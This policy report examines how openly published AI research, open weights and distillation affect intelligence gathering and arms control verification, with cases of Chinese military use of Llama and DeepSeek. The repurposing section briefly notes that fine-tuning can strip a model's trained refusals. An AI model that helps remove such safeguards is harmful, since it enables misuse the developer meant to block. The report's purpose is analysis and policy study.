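# Openly Published AI Research and Its Effects on Scientific Openness, Intelligence Gathering and Arms Control Verification

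## What is public in AI research and what is kept back

Openly published AI research consists of papers describing methods, code, datasets and, in many cases, finished models that anyone can read, download or run. Universities and companies have released such work for decades, and today's commercial systems are based on it. A start-up or a foreign defence ministry can therefore use this research without repeating most of the work behind it.

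Intelligence services want to know what other states can do with AI, and any treaty limiting AI would need a way to check that its members complied. That openness affects both tasks, since much of the relevant knowledge is on public websites. But researchers no longer take openness for granted. Companies that once published freely now treat some results as trade secrets, and scientists disagree about whether certain discoveries made with AI should be published at all.

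Whether AI is "public" depends on the part in question. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, begins as a design. Engineers write code to implement the design, then use thousands of specialised chips to train the model on an enormous body of text. The result is a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Whoever has the weights can run and modify the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and sells access.

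In late 2026, some companies published the weights of their new models and others did not. The Paris company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, the first open-weight model it had developed itself. The American company Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Opus 5.5 private, so customers can use the model but cannot copy it.

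### The parts of an AI system

Ideas are the most public part of AI research. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Large 4 has a trillion parameters (individual weights), of which only 49 billion are active at any moment. Ergo has a similar design. In this design, called a "mixture of experts", the network consists of many sub-networks, and each fragment of text passes through only a few of them, which saves computation. Other researchers had published the design years earlier, so both companies could take it from the literature. But companies choose which of their own ideas to publish, and a paper may report that a method works while leaving out the settings that made it work.

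Developers who release weights almost always release the code that runs the finished model too, because the weights are no use without it. The download page for Amazon's Ergo, for example, gives a few lines of code that start the model with standard free tools. Developers release training code less often. The European Open Source AI Index, which audits how open each release is, found no training code for Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4.

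Developers usually keep training data back, even when they publish a model's weights. The same audit found Large 3's weights on a public site but no information about the data used for pretraining (the first stage, on bulk text) or for the fine-tuning that shapes a model's behaviour afterwards. A technical page from the chip maker NVIDIA, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, has "Undisclosed" in every field about the training set. Mistral has said that Large 4's training covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union, which describes the data without supplying it. Developers withhold data partly for commercial advantage and partly because of copyright, since they rarely own the texts they train on and could not lawfully republish many of them.

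AI companies differ on whether to release their models' weights. Mistral planned to test Large 4 for about three weeks with developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities before releasing its weights, a sensible precaution because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. Licence terms also vary. Mistral released Large 3 under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model. It planned its own licence for Large 4, and Amazon also wrote its own for Ergo. A custom licence can forbid particular uses but cannot physically prevent them.

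Companies generally withhold the weights of their better models. Amazon (2026) tested open and closed models on internal software-engineering tasks that it had kept out of training. Ergo solved 65.4% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%, and GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model of the previous generation, solved 55.3%. The gap between Ergo and Opus 5.5 was much wider on a companion test of very long tasks, where they solved 20.5% and 60.1%. But on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9%, ahead of every closed model in Amazon's table. Secret weights therefore give a large advantage on some work but no visible advantage on other work. Amazon had a product to promote and chose which tests to show.

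Compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model, is public only as a description. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and from those two figures an outsider can estimate the total. If each chip sustained about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a reasonable guess for that generation of hardware, then:

4,000 chips × 60 days × 86,400 seconds a day × 10¹⁵ operations a second ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

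A developer that keeps the number of chips and the duration to itself makes this sum impossible.

Someone who knows the figure or downloads the weights still needs the machines. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and its smallest version fills 626 gigabytes, according to the software directory TrustList's *Ergo* (2026). A single Nvidia data-centre chip cannot hold that much in memory. (The download page shows 598 billion parameters, probably because it counts storage units that hold two parameters each.) The French trade publication LeMagIT judged in *Amazon Ergo* (2026) that the model's size would make it difficult to run on a customer's own premises. Amazon has also tuned the model for its own chips, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

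The rest is practical know-how. Engineers who have trained a large model know how to mix the data, what to do when a run on thousands of chips starts to go wrong, and which published tricks are not worth trying. Scholars of science call this tacit knowledge, and people acquire it mainly by doing the work or by hiring someone who has. Stanciuc reports that three weeks of extra training raised Large 4's scores in coding and cyber defence. It is useful for a competitor to learn that this improvement is possible, but they would still need the training recipe.

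Much less is public about Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic publishes research papers and, with its major models, a "system card" that reports its tests of the model's abilities and risks. Outsiders can also test the model by sending it tasks, as Amazon did, but they cannot retrain it or run it on their own machines. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI increasingly withhold their dataset sizes, parameter counts and computing costs, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field.

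### Whether companies disclose less than they did

The main measure of openness is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which since 2023 has scored major developers of foundation models (the Stanford group's term for large, general-purpose models) on whether they disclose 100 specific pieces of information. The first edition covered ten companies. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that Meta's open-weight Llama 2 ranked first and Amazon's Titan Text last, with 12 out of 100. The average score had reached 58 by 2024, but then fell to 40 across 13 companies, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). IBM ranked first in that edition, and xAI and Midjourney ranked last. Companies were most secretive about training data and training compute.

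The 18-point fall probably overstates the change. For 2025 the Stanford team added indicators, made several old ones stricter, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The scores also depend on how much companies cooperate. In 2024 the companies gave the team previously unpublished information that bore on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If every one of those earned a point, the 2024 average without them would have been about 41, close to the 2025 figure. In 2025 only seven of the 13 companies submitted reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and the team compiled the other six itself. Declining to submit a report reduces openness, but less than withdrawing facts that were already public. The six included Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so a company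 can release its weights and still disclose little about how it made them.

Openness is harder to measure for research papers, because nobody outside a company knows what its staff decided not to write up. The best-known report is from the Financial Times, which wrote in April 2025 that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The newspaper cited current and former researchers at the laboratory. A six-month delay gives a company a useful head start in a field where companies replace their best models several times a year.

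*2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies, also found that developers increasingly share information privately, and that voluntary commitments and recent laws focus on private disclosure. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the review covered more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 developers. It examined such things as whether companies publish usage figures and report incidents, and found uneven progress. A government that receives the private reports may know more than before, while the public and other governments know less.

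### Two meanings of "public domain"

Published work can be in the public domain in two separate legal senses. In copyright law, the phrase means that nobody holds exclusive rights to a work. Kop (2020) uses this sense in *AI & Intellectual Property* when proposing a new public domain model for creations and inventions that AI produces. In export control, it means that information is already published or open to the public, and governments generally do not require a licence to send such information abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states coordinate their controls on dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military applications), specifies that copyright restrictions do not take a technology out of the public domain. A copyrighted journal article is therefore in the public domain under export control rules, though not under copyright law. Debates about AI and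 national security use the export-control sense.

### Intelligence collection and arms control verification

Intelligence collection is a government's gathering of information about others, often against their wishes. Agencies sort it by source. Human intelligence comes from agents and informants, signals intelligence from intercepted transmissions, geospatial intelligence from satellite and aerial images, and "measurement and signature" intelligence from physical traces such as heat or radiation. Open-source intelligence, a term unrelated to open-source software, comes from material anyone may lawfully read, including published AI research. *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (Davis, 2019) lists these streams and describes agencies with more material than their analysts can absorb. It also mentions that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, is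 developing a remedy that uses neural networks to search images, text and video for signs of weapons proliferation.

Arms control verification is the methods that parties to an agreement use to gain confidence that the others are complying. The usual standard, set by Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary quoted in *AI Verification* (2021), is that a state should be able to detect any militarily significant violation, though not necessarily every violation, early enough to respond and deny the violator its benefit. States rely partly on inspections and partly on "national technical means", which are their own satellites, sensors and intercepts. The US State Department's *Treaty Verification Needs* (2013) described these means as significant in New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026. Public information may also help. *Open and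 Crowd-Sourced Data*, a study of treaty verification tools, set out to assess the use of social media posts, public sensors and mobile phone data.

Arms control verification and intelligence gathering overlap, though inspectors tend to dislike hearing their work described as intelligence, according to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). Observations that confirm a state's compliance can also expose its weaknesses. Every agreement with inspections therefore trades some security for transparency, and a state will refuse to sign if it would lose too much security. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence policy outlet, lists the questions this raises for AI: what inspectors would have to observe, who would have to reveal it, what else would be revealed, and whether inspectors would detect a breach soon enough for the knowledge to be useful. It adds that verification cannot create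 a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

### Davis's argument

Zachary Davis, a senior fellow at Livermore, argued briefly in a March 2019 paper, and again in the October article, that AI is a "quintessentially dual-use technology" that is "freely available to everyone" and is developed beyond the reach of government controls. In Davis's view, governments depend on private companies for the research, software, hardware and expertise that military AI requires. Many countries will therefore build their military AI with the same experts, companies and supply chains, which creates conflicts of interest for the firms and security weaknesses for the states. Davis also holds that no country can enjoy all the benefits of AI while denying them to its adversaries, and expects any lead to be temporary.

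Davis was writing mostly about pattern recognition, such as software that finds missiles in satellite images. "Freely available" is too broad a description for the models of 2026. It fits published ideas, the code that runs models, and weights like Ergo's, but not training data, the strongest closed weights or the chips. A government can control at least the chips, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. The point about private companies has held up better. Mistral and Amazon decided for themselves to release their weights, and Anthropic decided to withhold its own.

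*Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie, 2018) summarises a September 2018 workshop at Livermore on which Davis's paper drew. According to the summary, participants doubted that traditional arms control could contain destabilising uses of AI, because the dual-use nature of most AI "would make verification nearly impossible". The summary gives no supporting analysis, so this is only an expert judgement.

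If Davis is even partly right, intelligence services learn little about what a rival has built by studying its methods when its engineers work from the same papers and weights as everyone else. They would need to look for chips, data, people and intentions instead. Model weights are also harder for arms control inspectors to count than missiles, because the same file might sort hospital records or select targets, and anyone can copy it overnight. A treaty between governments would also have to cover companies and individuals who never signed it. Negotiators could try to limit the scarcer inputs, chiefly compute, but this would work only if those inputs determine what a model can do.

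## How a published method becomes someone else's working system

An engineer who wants to use a published AI method normally reads the paper, reproduces the result on a small model, scales it up and then tries to improve on it. Reading the paper takes few resources, but each later step depends less on what the original researchers published and more on chips, data, money and experience.

### From paper to working system

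A good paper contains the idea, the equations and the method's scores. The scores matter because a competitor who sees them knows that the method works and may be worth copying. Readers need enough expertise to judge which parts of the method produced the result.

The engineer can often reproduce the result at small scale by starting from the original code, free training software and an open-weight model. A few rented chips may be enough. The engineer finds any missing settings, such as how fast the model should learn or how to filter the data, by trial and error. Sometimes a copy requires only a small-scale effort. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent text, because it feared misuse. By August two recent master's graduates had built a similar model and posted it online, as Léveillé recounted in *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition*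 (2019). But GPT-2 had only 1.5 billion parameters, about a seven-hundredth as many as Ergo.

At full scale, published material covers much less of what a developer needs. Z.ai, a Chinese company, trained its GLM-5 model on 28.5 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and a newcomer would have to assemble a similar dataset. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included its data recipe. The newcomer would also need engineers with the tacit knowledge to train at that scale.

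Chips are the largest expense. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to train. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, training would occupy 2,000 chips for more than three weeks. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 16 times as much compute, but labels that estimate speculative. Yet DeepSeek's model came out four months after GPT-5 and scored 146 on Epoch's general index, compared with GPT-5's 150. A follower can save compute because methods improve every year and others have already made some of the expensive mistakes.

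Chips are also unevenly distributed. The United States has received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). American limits on advanced computing could lengthen the time between releases at the Chinese company Moonshot from six months to a year or more, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

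Developers improve on a method partly by combining it with other people's methods. *GLM-5 Scales Up* describes how Z.ai built GLM-5 with DeepSeek's "sparse attention", which saves computation on long documents by processing only the most relevant parts. Z.ai combined this with its own publicly released training software. Going beyond such combinations takes many failed experiments, and researchers disagree about how much compute those require.

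### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore, Davis's laboratory, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified literature. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The laboratory called this test the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that some unknown "nth" country would be the next to get the bomb.

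The physicists could ask for calculations and technical help, as long as their helpers also used only open information. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing, so that no one could reveal by a facial expression that they were on the right track. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, which they considered harder to design than the uranium type dropped on Hiroshima, and finished their design after about three years, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington.

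Accounts differ on whether the design would have worked. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, reportedly told Dobson that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". A State Department memo also called the design workable. But two Livermore reviewers, using computer codes that the team lacked, calculated different results and wrote that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). Government censors have removed most of the technical discussion. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, found no clear evidence of success or failure, and suspected a yield of a few kilotons at most.

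The experiment is therefore good evidence that able newcomers can produce a serious design using a library, though it does little to show that the design will work. These newcomers were also unusual, since Frank put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and they could use Livermore's computers.

The experiment left out production, which requires facilities, fuel and staff that reading cannot supply. Its rules excluded engineering and fabrication, and the physicists assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants and workshops. An appendix to their report estimated that the plutonium would require a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, and another $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

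AI differs from nuclear weapons in that a company can give away the product of the most expensive stage by releasing a model's weights. The recipient then needs only enough chips to run the model. If the company publishes only a paper, its readers are in much the same position as Dobson and Selden, who wrote that they had two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos: a large technical literature published since 1945, and "knowing that a bomb could be built".

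### How DeepSeek reproduced reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model that worked through a problem at length before answering. The release showed competitors that such a model could be built. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI kept the algorithm, the rewards, the training data and the model's size secret, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

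DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm, which it had published in February 2024 under the name GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a program gives each answer a reward, r. The algorithm then compares each answer with its group:

advantage of an answer = (its r − the group's average r) ÷ the group's standard deviation of r

Suppose that four of 16 answers to a maths problem are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO saves a good deal of memory because it doesn't train a second neural network to estimate how well the model should do, as common older algorithms did.

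DeepSeek had to discover for itself what to reward. Its researchers had little success with scoring each intermediate step or with searching through partial solutions as a chess program does. A much simpler approach worked. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), they gave their general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, no human examples of reasoning and rewarded it only for following the required format and for answers that a program could confirm were correct, for instance by running the code.

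The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages, its developers reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They fixed this in four stages:

1. They trained V3 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. They applied reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. They had the model write many answers, kept the best, added material on other subjects, and trained on the resulting set of about 800,000 samples.
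4. They ran a final round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of request, using neural networks to judge how helpful and harmless the answers were.

According to the survey, the developers could use those neural judges only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. An outsider could not have learned any of this from OpenAI's announcement.

DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview, and Alibaba's Qwen team previewed one the same month. DeepSeek released R1's weights and paper on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

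But in September 2024 DeepSeek already had experienced staff, thousands of chips and a strong general-purpose model nearing completion. The company put the rental cost of the chips for V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, which excludes earlier experiments. The 130 days is how long a well-equipped laboratory needed once it knew that the idea worked, and a group without those resources would have taken far longer.

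R1's paper gave later groups much more to work with than OpenAI had given DeepSeek, but it still left things out. In March 2025 researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported in *DAPO* that they had applied plain GRPO to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The trained model scored 30 on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, while DeepSeek had reported 47 after training the same starting model. The researchers reached 50 after diagnosing and fixing several faults in the training, and they published their fixes, code and data. Other groups tried to reduce the computation that reasoning requires, and *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (June 2025) cites at least seven methods for shortening a model's reasoning.

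### Distillation

A competitor can also learn from the model itself, without reading the paper or knowing how the model was made. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The strict version uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which usually requires access to its weights. An outsider with a paid account sees only text, but can send the teacher many thousands of questions and train the student to produce similar answers.

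DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, a process called distillation. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6 on the AIME after distillation, compared with 47 after its own reinforcement learning. For a model of that size, training on a better model's answers worked much better than repeating the method that produced them.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that V3's training data came from the web and so included some text written by AI. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have copied it directly.

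Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes to Chinese models in general. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories. The analyst also found that Chinese scores on one popular index had risen faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, despite China's shortage of chips. Distillation could explain the faster rise, but there are other possible explanations. Catching up is easier when others have shown which direction to take, companies tune their models for popular tests, and the analyst picked the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories.

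If a company stops publishing papers but keeps selling access to its model, others can still copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. The company can block suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, but both measures also inconvenience paying customers. Distillation is limited because it requires a better model to copy, so it helps developers catch up more than it helps them overtake.

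### Measuring the lag

Researchers summarise this as a lag, the time between a capability appearing in a leading model and a follower matching it. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used the Progress Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI used its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests), and Mozilla looked at the length of task that models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared Chinese models with American ones. Two studies covered only hacking: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

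| Source | Date (2026) | Follower and leader | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open) and closed models | General ability | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | December | Ergo (American, open) and closed models | General ability | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | May | Open and closed models | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | September | Open and closed models | Length of task | 4.4 months |
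| AISI | July | Open and closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | Open and closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Five fields, some tests private | 8 months |
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3 and American models | Mostly agent and coding tasks | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3 and American models | General ability (Epoch's index) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

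For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a public closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level. Raschka also gives a second figure, 93 days, which counts up to 3 December and grows daily until a better open model appears. EconoTimes mistook the second figure for the time Moonshot had needed to catch up. Customers could already use the model from 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1.

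An anonymous source gave Reuters a similar number on 6 December. Describing the downside of a pause in AI cryptography research at American companies, the source mentioned estimates that put Chinese models only 90 days behind, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The source did not identify the estimates, but Raschka's figure had appeared three days earlier and may be one of them. Ninety days fairly describes the best Chinese model's lag on a general index, but it is at the short end of the range.

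The choice of tests explains much of that range. CAISI treats each model as a student sitting an exam. Model i has an ability θᵢ, question j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and CAISI then checks when American models had the ability that the Chinese model has now. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked only two months behind. It scored 97% on one set of contest mathematics, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but only 44% on CAISI's own private programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese competitor, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

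Companies can tune a model for a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by eight to ten months on private tests and by four to six months on public ones.

Hacking ability is harder to compare. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the networks. AISI made little effort to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it may have slightly underrated them. The open models were also far cheaper, with a long attack run costing $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi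 K3 together and placed it well below the newest American models. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

All of these measurements start from the day a company announces a model, so they understate the lag behind what laboratories have privately. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. The measurements also cover only past models, and a follower may need more or less time to match today's best model than it took to match the last one. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement.

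Kimi K3.1 Pro may already have beaten that forecast. It matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. Epoch gives Fable 5.1 a score of 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), while scaling01 had put Mythos Preview at 161. The comparison mixes two indexes, so it is only suggestive.

The lag shows no steady trend. Epoch measured about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, in the newsletter Interconnects, put the lag at perhaps three to five months, down from the six to nine that people had been debating. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from its 2025 range of six to ten months, but Barry's later figure is near the top of AISI's new range.

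### Whether secret teams gain little

Léveillé, a RAND researcher who had spent nearly a decade on military AI projects, argued in 2019 that keeping algorithms secret was hardly worth the effort. In the 2017 ImageNet image-recognition contest, 29 of 38 entries had exceeded 95% accuracy. In another contest, to design images that fool a classifier, the top five of 91 entries scored between 75% and 78%. Léveillé called this clustering of top scores the "AI competition hypothesis" and concluded that a secret team, even with government backing, was unlikely to do much better than public ones. The Pentagon could therefore publish most of its algorithms, because a rival would gain little beyond what was already available. Léveillé proposed checking the hypothesis against later benchmark results.

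Those results support part of it, since the leaders are close together. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, and that Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But all of them are closed models, whereas Léveillé had expected a large public community to lead. Competing companies that hire from the same pool and read the same papers seem to converge even when they keep their newest work secret.

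Some of the bunching comes from the tests, as Léveillé acknowledged it might. When most entries score above 95%, a better method can't score much higher. For example, the four models CAISI compared all scored between 93% and 96% on one university mathematics contest, but ranged from 41% to 78% on CAISI's private programming test.

Hacking is the clearest case against the hypothesis. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both closed models, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Three months later, the best Chinese open model was still less than half as successful as the top American models, so secretive teams had a substantial advantage for at least that long.

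Léveillé also predicted that any lead over the public would be small and brief. The lead has been fairly brief, at two to eight months on most measures, but a few months can be a large lead when models improve this fast. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4 ÷ 5.5). AISI regards the delay as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download equally capable ones.

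## How public AI is adapted to purposes its authors did not intend

Some people take a finished model and use it for a purpose that its developers had not planned or had expressly forbidden. Companies that catch up with a leading laboratory, by contrast, usually share its goal of building a better general-purpose model. Repurposing a model costs far less because the developer has already paid for the training. Chinese military researchers have done this with American open-weight models, and criminals have done it with Chinese models.

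### Retraining a model, changing its goal or building it into something else

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a new and much smaller set of examples. The model keeps most of what it learned before and picks up the vocabulary, facts or habits of the new material. A common rule of thumb gives the computing work for language models:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter version of its Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, using about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100,000 dialogues of 1,000 tokens each would add 100 million tokens and take about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a twenty-thousandth of the original computation. One chip sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in a little over two hours. Fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals that a developer trained into the model, so those safeguards restrict only people who don't modify the weights.

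Changing the goal can be even simpler. Many AI systems search for whatever scores highest on a formula. A route planner for cyclists might use this one:

score = − journey time − steepness

Changing the second minus sign to a plus makes the planner look for hills, which a racing cyclist might want. The map and the search method stay the same, because a system that can avoid something must already be able to recognise it. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) showed that researchers can switch a drug-discovery model from avoiding harm to seeking it.

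An engineer can also build the model into a larger system without changing it, and the model's developer may never find out what that system does. In a drone, an image-recognition model can send an object's position to the autopilot, which then steers. Engineers also write "harnesses" for language models, which are programs that give a model tools, manage its memory and determine when a human should step in. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes harnesses as particularly valuable to hackers and to those defending against them.

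### Military use of Llama and DeepSeek

The best-known case of military fine-tuning is ChatBIT, which six Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). According to a Reuters report that November, carried by The Japan Times (2024), the researchers built ChatBIT from Llama 2 13B to gather and process intelligence and give reliable information for operational decisions. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that they trained it on 100,000 military dialogues but did not specify its exact uses.

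The paper is good evidence that the work took place, since the researchers published it themselves, but weak evidence of a military advantage. No public account shows a unit using ChatBIT, and the underlying model was nearly a year old and small even by the standards of the time.

Meta's terms of use prohibited military applications, but RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that such bans are hard to enforce. Meta might sue a company with American customers, but it has little power over a Chinese military academy. Within days of the Reuters report, Meta changed its own policy and opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

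The PLA has since turned to Chinese models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the PLA published over three years. They include requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, among others. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek system that would translate, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. The PLA also sought DeepSeek models for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, for propaganda, and for a cyber training range in Anhui province.

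In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. It wanted them to run "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. The first of these was probably DeepSeek's best-known model of that size, which is a version of Meta's Llama, an American model, retrained on answers from DeepSeek's R1.

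Estimates of the number of such requests vary. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports dozens of procurement documents in six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Reuters found about a dozen tenders in 2025, according to Taiwan News. Both numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the PLA's procurement platform posts every day, though it presumably omits secret purchases.

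A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether the product arrived or worked. McFaul and Bresnick accept that their documents cannot support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. Some evidence is firmer. Cheung and Lau report that private companies have won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools. They also report that a senior engineer who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that the design team was using DeepSeek. TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 km/h. Communist Party officials promoted the P60 as a showcase, so its abilities outside a demonstration are hard to judge.

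ChatBIT went against the stated wishes of the developer whose model it was built on, but DeepSeek may not object to the PLA's use of its models. R1's licence permits any use, and a US State Department spokesperson said that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Chinese military experts disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. Cheung and Lau cite a study that put DeepSeek at about an eighth of GPT-4's size and therefore small enough for drones. This cannot be true of the full V3 and R1 models, which each have 671 billion parameters and fill hundreds of gigabytes, far more than a small drone's computer can hold. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy objected that R1 was too large for small platforms, but they reportedly preferred V3 as "more compact", although the two are the same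 size. They may have meant the small distilled versions. Such basic confusion suggests that some of the enthusiasm comes from people with little experience of running the models.

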